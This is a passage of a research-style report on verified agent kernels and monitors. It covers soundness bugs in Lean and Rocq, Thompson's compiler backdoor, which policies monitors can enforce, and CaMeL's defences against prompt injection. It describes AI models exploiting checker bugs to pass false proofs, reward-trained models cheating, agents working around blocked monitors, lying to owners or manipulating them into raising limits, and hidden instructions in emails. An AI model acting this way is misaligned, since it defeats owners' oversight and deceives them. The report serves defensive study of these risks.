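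Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying, because an agent that has planned everything in advance never has to trust a later version of itself. They also prove a result for an agent that decides one action at a time, but that result requires "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They describe their results as sketches and think such theorems are far from giving practical advice. Even a finished theorem of this kind would not show that a payment gate keeps to its limit, since an agent can choose to keep code that is wrong.

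An owner avoids the obstacle by using a proof checker outside the system, as long as the gate cannot install its own replacements. The checker only has to confirm that T proves the new gate safe, and the owner then trusts that what T proves is true. The gate's code should therefore contain no procedure for replacing itself, and the signing system should handle every update.

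## Faults in the code and tools that a proof takes on trust

The payment gate's proof covers the comparison of *r* with 100 − *spent*. It depends on, but does not verify, the code that reads the agent's message, the code that saves *spent* to the disk, and the tools that checked the proof. Researchers have searched verified software for faults, and nearly all those they found were in code and tools of this kind.

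### Sixteen bugs around three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers. They read the code, tested it with faulty networks and disks, and found 16 bugs:

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example | What a similar bug could do to the payment gate |
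|---|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 11 | After a temporary error in opening a file, Verdi's server ignored its saved data | The gate restarts with *spent* at 0 and approves another 100 |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the server to ignore repeated requests | A message that arrives twice causes two payments of 40 |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success when the prover had crashed | A gate with no valid proof passes the build |

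The interface code connects the proved part of a program to the network and the disk. Nine of the 11 bugs in it made servers crash or hang. Another bug let a client insert extra commands into a single request, because Verdi's server did not properly separate the client's data from the commands around it. Such a bug would be especially serious in an agent kernel, since the agent writes the requests.

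IronFleet ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include the feature.

The faulty build tool accepted any program when the prover crashed, even one that asserted something false. Dafny, which Moon and Varshney later used for PocketFlow, also reported success if the user interrupted it at the wrong moment. The developers fixed both faults.

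Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols the servers use to agree with each other. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the corresponding protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. The difference in the protocols is still good evidence that the proofs worked.

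They attribute this to redundancy. A proved component violates its specification only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it. Interface code lacks this protection, so a single mistake is enough to cause a fault.

Proved code can also fail in ways that its specification leaves out. In Verdi, a procedure that a tool had generated from verified code ran out of memory when a server fell more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof did not cover how much memory the procedure needed.

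The interface components typically had only a few hundred lines, a tiny fraction of the code that the proofs took on trust. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these components, the specifications and the tools, and the tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. The payment gate's owner could similarly test what happens when a message arrives twice, or when the file containing *spent* will not open.

### A verified compression library

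Ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved it correct in Lean. One of the main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data of less than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, from To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was asked to attack lean-zip in April 2026.

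The author first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn that the code was verified and give up. Claude then set up 16 fuzzers, programs that generate inputs and watch for crashes. They ran for about 19 hours and tried almost 106 million inputs. Claude also hand-wrote 48 files that imitated known attacks on zlib.

The fuzzing found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it exposed two other faults:

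- The Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, could write past the end of its allotted memory. A size calculation wrapped around to a small number, as in the 8-bit gate.
- The part of lean-zip that reads archive files trusted the size written in a file's header. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. This parser had no theorems at all.

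The lean-zip author considers the absence of bugs in the proved code the more remarkable finding, and concludes that verification works where people apply it. An earlier study of compilers supports this. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it found more than 325 bugs across 11 compilers, including 11 bugs in the verified compiler CompCert. The lean-zip author adds that CompCert's unverified front end had bugs but its verified optimisation passes had none.

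A less favourable reading is that people run the whole program, not just the proved part. A malicious archive opened with lean-zip could trigger a fault in a component the theorem did not cover. The runtime fault also affected every version of Lean up to that point, so a payment gate written in Lean might have contained it too.

The two readings are compatible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for the value of the proofs than the first reading suggests. Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs with no proofs. The unverified archive parser crashed, but it did not itself corrupt memory either. The fuzzers also tested mainly for crashes and memory errors, whereas the main theorem is about getting the right data back. To measure what the proofs added, someone would have to compare lean-zip with a similar Lean program without proofs.

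### Why a small checker is enough

The tools that check proofs can have faults too. Proof assistants limit the effect of these faults by separating how a proof is found from how it is checked. A person, an automatic tool or an AI model may use any method to find the proof, but the finished proof consists of small steps that must each follow a rule of the logic. For example, one rule allows B to be concluded from A and "if A, then B".

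The proof checker only has to confirm the steps of a proof, so it can be much smaller than the software that finds them. If a fault in that software produces an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, so a false theorem can get through only if there is a fault in the checker or in something it runs on.

Dafny does not separate the two in this way. According to Fonseca and colleagues, it relies on another verifier, Boogie, which relies on Z3, and verifiers of this type have become extremely complex. PocketFlow's proof therefore depends on more trusted code than a proof in Lean does.

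A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a false theorem. People usually demonstrate one with a proof of falsehood, a proof of a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, an AI model could use the same fault to "prove" that a gate with no limit never pays out more than 100.

### What the checker runs on

A checker with perfect source code can still accept a false proof if the compiler translates it wrongly. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how somebody could arrange this on purpose and hide it:

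1. An attacker changes a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that logs users in.
2. The attacker makes the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and insert both changes whenever it compiles a new version of itself.
3. After compiling this version once, the attacker restores the original source code.

The compiled compiler still contains both changes and passes them on to every later version, even though anyone who reads the source of the compiler or the login program will now find nothing wrong. A compiler altered in this way could also make a sound proof checker accept one particular false theorem. A second checker written in a different language makes the attack harder, because the attacker would also have to alter a different compiler.

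The faults that developers have reported in the code that Lean's checker relies on were accidental. According to Lean's release notes of 21 August (Lean, 2026), old versions of GMP, a library for calculating with large numbers, have bugs that can make Lean accept incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had used such a version. Independent checkers that do not use GMP would catch the error.

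The same notes describe a fault in the runtime's memory management that someone could have used to construct a proof of falsehood on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

Lean also lets a proof rely on the result of running compiled code, which adds the compiler to the trusted computing base. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits reports finding a text-handling procedure whose compiled version gave a different answer from its logical definition. This contradiction was enough to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof checker was not at fault, and the usual check of the theorem's axioms would have shown that the proof relied on compiled code.

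### False proofs that passed in 2026

In 2026, researchers using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq. Rocq, formerly called Coq, has had soundness bugs before, and its developers keep a public list of critical bugs in stable releases since version 8.0, including some they have not fixed. An August vulnerability record from OSV, *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, describes a case in which Rocq reported that a consistency check was on while the proof checker was not enforcing it.

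Rocq's checker also validated the xv6 proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long and mostly written by AI agents. There is no sign that this proof depends on a soundness bug. But its developers say nobody has to read it because Rocq checks it, so confidence in the result depends heavily on the checker.

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in July. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to the notice of 22 July from Lean (2026), the bug could be exploited only if malicious code ran in the same process as the proof checker, and such code already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect people who used Comparator, which checks a submitted proof against a trusted copy of the theorem.

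The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that a simple procedure on whole numbers always ends at 1. The disproof had no gaps or additional axioms, and Lean accepted it because the official checker had failed to examine part of one definition. Three days later, Lean (2026) released a fix and warned that the bug could be exploited even when Comparator was used.

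Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean, did not have this bug. But an older version of it also accepted the false disproof, because of an unrelated bug that its developer had just fixed.

The notes of 10 August from Lean (2026) list fixes for five soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five affected people who used Comparator without a second checker. Eleven days later, Lean fixed three more faults that allowed a proof of falsehood, including the memory fault in the runtime. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three, using the company's internal models.

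According to the September notes from Lean (2026), only a deliberately constructed input triggers the three bugs found at OpenAI. The bugs matter to people who check proofs from untrusted sources, not to a team that writes its own. AI models count as an untrusted source, so the bugs matter to anyone who checks AI-written proofs for an agent kernel.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Suppose two checkers each wrongly accept 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that both accept the same bad proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or 1 in a million.

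Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual argument for independent checkers: programmers have written versions of Lean's checker in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. The article is about a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis with roughly 17 million lines of Lean, too long for anyone to read.

The general formula does not assume independence:

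P(both accept) = P(first accepts) × P(second accepts, given that the first did)

Four of the 2026 bugs in the official checker or its runtime give a rough idea of the second factor:

| Fault in the official checker or its runtime | How nanoda handled it |
|---|---|
| Part of a definition escaped examination (the Collatz case) | An older version accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug |
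| The result of a comparison depended on earlier comparisons | Rejected both false proofs that an OpenAI agent produced |
| A test for whether something is a proposition gave a wrong answer | Accepted the false proof |
| A memory counter overflowed | Unaffected, because it does not use Lean's runtime |

Even if nanoda was up to date, one of the four false proofs got past both checkers. Four cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that the chance of the second checker accepting a bad proof that the first has accepted is closer to 1 in 4 than to 1 in 1,000. If the first checker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of accepting a bad proof, the chance that both accept it would then be about 1 in 4,000.

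Repeated attempts raise the risk of accepting a bad proof. Even with full independence, if each bad proof had a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, a model that submitted a million different ones would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted, since 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

The calculation does not apply if somebody writes a proof to pass both checkers, because all the figures so far are for bad proofs drawn at random. A model that knows of a suitable bug in each checker can construct a proof that exploits both. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture worked this way. The part that Lean's checker never examined contained an expression that the older nanoda accepted. A second checker still helps, because an attacker usually has to find another bug, but it does not divide the risk by 1,000.

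Bug reports can make that search easier. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes in a postmortem quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that somebody had reported the bug in nanoda shortly before the false disproof appeared. Kumar believes this was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. De Moura advises keeping both checkers up to date.

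### Repairs, more checkers and simpler logics

Defenders of proof assistants point first to how quickly developers fix these bugs. De Moura's team pushed a fix for the Collatz bug an hour after the report. The memory problem that Trail of Bits found took about three hours to fix, and the remaining mismatch took five days.

That speed is measured only from when somebody reports a bug. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* (2026), which rates the Collatz bug 6.8 out of 10 for severity, lists every Lean 4 release before the fix as affected. Anyone who relied on an untrusted proof checked with one of those releases should check it again with the repaired version, which is easy if they have kept the proof. A proof of the payment gate that does not rely on the bug should still pass, and the gate does not have to change.

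Ordinary testing is not well suited to finding soundness bugs in advance, because they are rare and, as *Lean4Lean* (2024) observes, tend to occur where the developers never considered that something could go wrong. The results from 2026 suggest that AI models are better at searching those places, which helps the developers as long as people report what the models find. The September release also added precautions against undiscovered bugs, such as checking the rules that the proof checker generates.

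*Lean4Lean* argues that Lean needs external checkers, and presents one written in Lean so that its developers can eventually prove it correct. However, that checker's treatment of data types was copied from the official checker, so it had the Collatz bug too. Lean's developers believe it does not have the August bug that nanoda shared. Running all three checkers would therefore probably have stopped each of the four false proofs in the table, if nanoda was up to date.

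Other checkers also share code. Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda* describes an experimental checker that correctly rejected all 49 invalid proofs in a public test. Its developers started from nanoda's code, so it may have inherited bugs that the 49 tests do not cover. An owner should therefore count only the checkers that were written separately.

Independent checkers are already used on large proofs. De Moura told Superinteressante (*Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*) that members of the Lean community had built their own checkers and run them on OpenAI's claimed Navier–Stokes proof, and that the proof passed.

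Others would give the checker less to do. Lean's checker has built-in rules for complicated data types, and the Collatz bug was in the code for these rules. Isabelle's core logic is simpler. It builds data types from more basic notions outside the proof checker, so a mistake in building them normally leads to a failed proof rather than a false theorem. Isabelle has still had soundness bugs and may have more, according to *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a post on Machine Logic, the blog of Isabelle's original developer, Lawrence Paulson.

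Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has begun something similar for it. His tool translates data types into simpler forms, and it caught both false proofs that OpenAI's agent built from the comparison bug. Kumar favours Candle, a proof checker he helped develop, which uses a simpler logic and has its own correctness proof. His company uses Candle, and he published the false disproof as part of its launch, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison.

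A simple logic would suit the payment gate, whose two obligations need only whole numbers and a few cases. Moving the xv6 or Signal proofs to such a logic would be harder, because their developers wrote them for the richer logics of Rocq and Lean.

### A bet on models that cheat

Two specialists in formal methods have bet $256, which the loser will pay to charity, on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will mislead experts within a year. The proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it. The specialist who bet that a proof will mislead experts wins if the programmers need 48 hours or longer to find that it is flawed. The flaw may be a soundness bug or a subtle mistake in the theorem's statement.

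The first specialist expects this to happen because AI companies have strong reasons to train models on Lean proofs. This training rewards a model when its proof passes, and models trained with rewards regularly learn to cheat. It is unclear whether OpenAI's models found the soundness bugs during a deliberate search or while trying to earn such a reward.

The second specialist, who writes Lean tools professionally, also expects more soundness bugs and models that exploit them, but thinks experts would notice. Lean offers many ways to inspect a suspicious proof. For example, writing out the faulty definition from the Collatz case as ordinary source code would produce an error message. Readers of that disproof could see that it was a cheat. This specialist worries more about a small trick inside a very long proof, since AI models can produce millions of lines.

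Even if the second specialist wins, we will learn little from the result about proofs that nobody examines. Experts examine a disproof of a famous conjecture because it is surprising. The owner of a payment gate expects a proof that the gate keeps to its limit, so the proof may be run through the proof checker without anyone reading it.

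## What a verified kernel does and does not settle about the agent's behaviour

Suppose the payment gate's proof is correct, the machine runs exactly the verified code, the proof checker has no faults, and the agent has no other route to the bank. The owner then knows that the agent will never spend more than 100. The owner still doesn't know whether the agent will buy the right thing, whether it will buy anything, or what it will tell the shop about the owner. A longer policy could settle some of these questions, but no program that only watches an agent and stops it can settle the others.

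### What a monitor can enforce by stopping an agent

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches one run of a program and can do nothing except stop it. Reference monitors and firewalls are of this kind. Such a monitor works under three restrictions:

- It sees only the run in front of it, so each run must obey or break the policy by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
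- It cannot see the future. If a run has broken the policy, the monitor cannot wait for later steps to put things right, because the program may end first. A run that has broken the policy must therefore stay in breach however it continues.
- It has to act at some point, so a run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. "The total paid never exceeds 100" is an example. If a run breaks this policy, one particular payment took the total over 100, and the gate can refuse that payment.

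"Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property. Suppose the owner asks the agent on Monday to find a hotel and has heard nothing by Friday. The agent might still reply on Saturday, so the run has not broken the policy, and the same is true after any number of days. The monitor therefore never detects a violation that would justify stopping the agent, and stopping it would only prevent a reply.

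A deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, but a monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the agent has to answer within 1,000 steps, the monitor can stop it just before the limit, which satisfies the policy but leaves the owner without a hotel booking. If the agent has to answer within ten seconds, time keeps passing after the monitor stops it, so the monitor cannot prevent a missed deadline. Schneider showed that every policy such a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but these examples show that it cannot enforce every safety property.

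### Monitors that can change actions

A monitor can do more if it can hold actions back and insert them later. Suppose the owner wants the agent to pay for both a flight and a hotel, or for neither. The run breaks this policy after the first payment and the second payment repairs it, so the policy is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to refuse the flight payment. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), study a monitor that could hold the flight payment, tell the agent that it had gone through, and send both payments once the agent requested the hotel. If that request never came, the monitor would send neither payment.

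This method provably works for a class called renewal properties, provided that software can check each finite run and that doing nothing is acceptable. In a renewal property, an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps returning to a point where everything so far is in order, as a series of completed bookings does. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties. It excludes the rule that an agent must eventually close everything it opens, if there are several things to open, because the agent could close each one and still always have another open.

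The method also depends on pretending that an action has happened. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then wait for the reply. The booking has the same problem if the agent needs the airline's confirmation before it can choose a hotel.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines gates for agents whose actions are irreversible. One example is a policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it refuses, it may block an agent that was going to confirm. Ray proves that a gate that never interferes with a compliant agent can enforce only safety properties, and that this remains true even if the gate can replace one action with another.

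That proof assumes that refusing an action is always safe. This is not true of the village's water pump, so it must be possible to replace the agent's command with the backup's.

### Secrets and pairs of runs

Non-interference means that a secret never influences what leaves the system, such as outgoing mail. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, illustrate it with an assistant that arranges meetings. It may tell people when its owner is free, but not why the owner is busy at other times. Consider two possible runs:

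| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Free days | Tuesday and Thursday | Tuesday and Thursday |
| Reason Wednesday is busy | Job interview | Team lunch |
| Day the assistant offers | Thursday | Tuesday |

Each offer is acceptable by itself, since the owner is free on both days. But if the assistant always behaves the same way in the same situation, the reason for Wednesday must have influenced the offer, because nothing else differs between the runs. A colleague who knew the assistant's habits could then work out that the owner had an interview.

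The definition therefore compares two runs, *t* and *t′*:

if *allowed*(*t*) = *allowed*(*t′*), then *output*(*t*) = *output*(*t′*).

Here, *allowed* is everything that the output may depend on, such as the request and the free days. A single run always passes this test, because its output equals itself. Pandey and colleagues conclude that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must miss every violation of non-interference, however intelligent it is. They asked nine language models to judge the actions in such a pair of runs one by one. The models approved almost all of the actions, but objected when they saw both runs together.

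Comparing runs is harder in practice because language models generate text partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance. A monitor would need many runs with each version of the secret, and the result would still be only statistical.

Schneider excludes theorem provers from his result because a proof can cover all runs at once. But a proof that assumes the model may return anything must also assume that the model's answer may depend on anything it has read. To prove non-interference, a developer must either keep secrets from the model or treat everything it produces after reading them as secret too.

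### How permitted actions combine into harm

Suppose an agent may read any file in its owner's workspace and send messages to a list of approved addresses. It reads a medical letter to find the date of an appointment, then includes the diagnosis in a message to a travel agency on the list. The agent had permission for both actions, and PocketFlow's invariants would allow them because none of the three restricts where the contents of a file go.

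Schneider shows that two monitors running together enforce both of their policies, but nothing more. Combining a rule about reading data with a rule about sending it does not produce a rule against leaking it. Zou and colleagues describe the reverse problem, in which an agent writes to a permitted file using content from a memory entry that an attacker has poisoned. Ordinary checks on system calls would not detect this.

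An agent can cause such harm without being hostile. Pandey and colleagues tested an agent built on an openly available model, and in 22 of 60 trials its actions were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each action suited the task made no measurable difference, while one that also considered the actions in combination prevented every case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the kinds of failure they tested, but the proof of an agent kernel does not cover the model's behaviour.

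A monitor can prevent the leak of the medical letter if it keeps track of what the agent has done. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states. It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on blocks every message. This rule is a safety property, so a monitor can enforce it, provided somebody has identified every way the program can send a message. But the rule would also stop the agent from doing its job, which was to read the appointment date and send it to the travel agency.

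More precise rules avoid this but are harder to write. The policy in the experiments with *Tether* has 24 rules and many lists of permitted items and exceptions. To find mistakes in such a policy, a language model tries either to prove in Lean that the rules never lead to a state the owner has defined as bad, or to find a sequence of actions that leads to one.

### Tracking where data came from

A rule about the contents of the medical letter would restrict the agent less than a rule about every message. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, attaches rules to data in this way. Its main purpose is to prevent prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions hidden in something it reads. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a stranger who emails an assistant telling it to forward all its owner's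 mail.

CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier idea of using two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

- The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees untrusted content.
- The quarantined model reads untrusted content and extracts information from it, but cannot use any tools.
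- The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. For each value, it records where the value came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, a policy examines the call and these records, and allows or refuses it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay a plumber's invoice. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the plumber's email, uses the quarantined model to extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. If the email contains an instruction to forward the user's mail, only the quarantined model receives it, and that model cannot add a step to the program.

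The email could still cause the quarantined model to return an attacker's account number. The payment gate would approve the transfer if it was within the limit of 100. In CaMeL, the interpreter has recorded that the number came from an email, so a policy can block payments to any account that did not come from the user or their address book. The medical letter would carry a list of permitted readers, so the agent could write to the travel agency but not include anything derived from the diagnosis.

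The program also exists before the agent acts, so software can analyse it in advance. CaMeLoT turns the program into a model with finitely many states and checks every path through it. It can therefore check liveness properties, such as a rule that the agent eventually closes every support ticket it opens. If the check fails, the privileged model receives a path that breaks the rule and can try to repair the program. CaMeLoT simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe programs. A program that passes may still stall if a tool never replies.

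#### What the tracking misses

Records of this kind follow data from one value to the next, but a secret can also influence which steps a program takes. In the calendar example, the word "Thursday" was not copied from the private entry. Software can catch such leaks by blocking almost everything an agent tries to disclose after reading a secret, but this also blocks many harmless messages.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's tracking misses some of these indirect influences. CaMeL's developers had left a formal treatment of their design to future work. Garby and colleagues instead designed a small programming language in which every value carries a label, and proved in Lean that every program in it satisfies a form of non-interference. The theorem covers agents that write and run their own code, and it applies to the interpreter that actually calls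 the model.

The theorem allows for randomness in the model's answers, but it does not cover what an attacker can learn from whether a program finishes. The language also lets a developer declare an untrusted value trustworthy. An auditor can find these declarations in the code but has to judge whether each one is justified. In tests with simulated banking tasks, the agent that Garby and colleagues built resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

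CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which one agent gives instructions to others. The first agent may handle untrusted text correctly but then include it in a message that another agent treats as a trusted request. The paper shows that, under mild assumptions, every such system that uses a tool with untrusted output has this weakness, even if each agent is secure by itself. Its remedy is to send instructions and untrusted data through separate channels.

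### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Most of these tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines everyday tasks with prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original evaluation on AgentDojo, eliminated nearly all attacks while keeping task performance comparable. Later work supports the claim about attacks better than the claim about task performance.

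*SecureClaw* (2026) compares CaMeL with the paper's own competing system, also called SecureClaw. None of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks when there was no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. Under attack, CaMeL completed 195 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356. The test required adapting CaMeL's published code, so these figures may understate what CaMeL can do.

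Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies, so their results show only the effect of separating the two models. In their tests with several agents, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it, and none with their extension. The extension reduced the number of tasks completed, but only modestly for the most capable models.

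These results suggest that better models will reduce the drawbacks of planning a task before reading the data. Better models may do less to reduce the drawbacks of the policies, because a policy that forbids payments to an account number found in an email will block payment of the plumber's invoice however good the plan is. The user could approve that payment by hand, but would then be doing part of the agent's work.

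CaMeL is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a version that uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. Some attacks that altered the screen's contents still misled the model reading it, even when the researchers added further checks.

### Why the width of the interface matters

As Moon and Varshney point out, a guarantee is stronger when the agent can request less. The payment gate and a command shell, which runs whatever command the agent types, are near the two extremes:

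| | Payment gate | Command shell |
|---|---|---|
| Possible requests | 256 amounts | Any text, including new programs |
| What a proof can guarantee | The total never exceeds 100 | Every command goes through the shell |
| What the owner has to examine | One limit and one account | Every file, program and connection the shell can reach |
| Secret information the agent can send out | At most 100 bits to one shop, ignoring timing | No useful limit |

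The figure of 100 bits follows from the spending limit. Suppose that one shop receives all the payments and sees their order and size but learns nothing from their timing, and that the gate sends nothing when the agent requests 0. There are 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> ways to split a total of *n* into an ordered series of whole-number payments. Adding these up for totals from 1 to 100, plus the case of no payments, gives exactly 2<sup>100</sup> possible series, which can encode 100 bits. The agent could therefore reveal a random 12-character password, which takes about 79 bits, but not a photograph.

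No comparable calculation is possible for the shell. A filter could examine each command before it runs, but a command may start a program that the agent has just written. A basic result in computer science is that no filter can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will do a particular thing, such as send a file.

A narrow interface also makes the agent less useful. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper whose designs restrict agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks". Such restrictions suit an agent that pays invoices better than one that writes software. A developer could replace the shell with specific actions such as "run the tests", but if the agent can write the tests, that action will run any code the agent puts in them.

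Even when actions are narrow, the number of combinations grows quickly. Four kinds of action form 16 ordered pairs, and 40 kinds form 1,600. A reviewer looking for harmful combinations also has to consider longer sequences.

Refusing an action may also lead the agent to try something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of safety methods, reports that agents sometimes found another unsafe route after a monitor blocked the first, or invented user identifiers to get past a check. A proof that covers every sequence of requests accounts for these further attempts, but only for the policy that was proved. Ray notes that for other policies, a test on recordings of an agent running without a gate may not show how the agent will behave with one.

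### What lies outside any boundary proof

Suppose the agent spends 60 on headphones and tells its owner that it compared ten shops, when it looked at only one. The kernel would allow both actions, because the payment obeyed the policy and the lie was an ordinary message. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation from their method because these depend on what a text means. Similarly, an agent kernel can check that a message about pensions went to the right person, but not that the advice in it was good. A world model could in principle cover the advice's effect on that person, but it would need to predict human behaviour.

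The agent can also weaken the boundary by manipulating its owner. If it persuades the owner to raise the limit to 500, the gate will correctly enforce the new limit.

To enforce a rule about content, such as "never send personal information to an unapproved address", a gate needs something to decide what counts as personal information. In practice this is often another language model, which will miss some violations and block some harmless messages. Developers can calibrate it so that, on average, it misses no more than a chosen share of violations, provided that future violations resemble the examples they used. Ray warns that meeting this target may require blocking everything, and that an attacker can reword messages so that they no longer resemble those examples.

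Researchers have also developed ways to bound how often a model's output breaks a rule. Moon and Varshney mention three:

- BEAVER calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that an output meets a requirement, such as having the right format or revealing no personal information.
- C³LLM estimates how often a model produces something harmful over a whole conversation, with a confidence interval.
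- Lumos lets developers describe a range of prompts and calculate such bounds for it.

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 conversations at random and finds no harmful answers. If the true rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, since (1 − 0.003)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.05. The tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%, but a service with a million conversations a day could still give almost 3,000 harmful answers daily. The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the sample, so it does not cover a user who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail.

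These methods need a way to recognise a failure. Software can easily check an output's format, but to test whether advice is good, somebody has to know what good advice would have been.

Moon and Varshney leave formally combining such bounds with their theorem to future work, but a simple version is possible for the payment gate. Suppose the owner gives the agent a new limit of 100 for each shopping trip, and tests show that it wastes money on at most 0.3% of trips. The average loss is then at most 0.30 per trip. If the agent behaves differently than it did in the tests, that average no longer holds, but the gate still limits the loss on each trip to 100.
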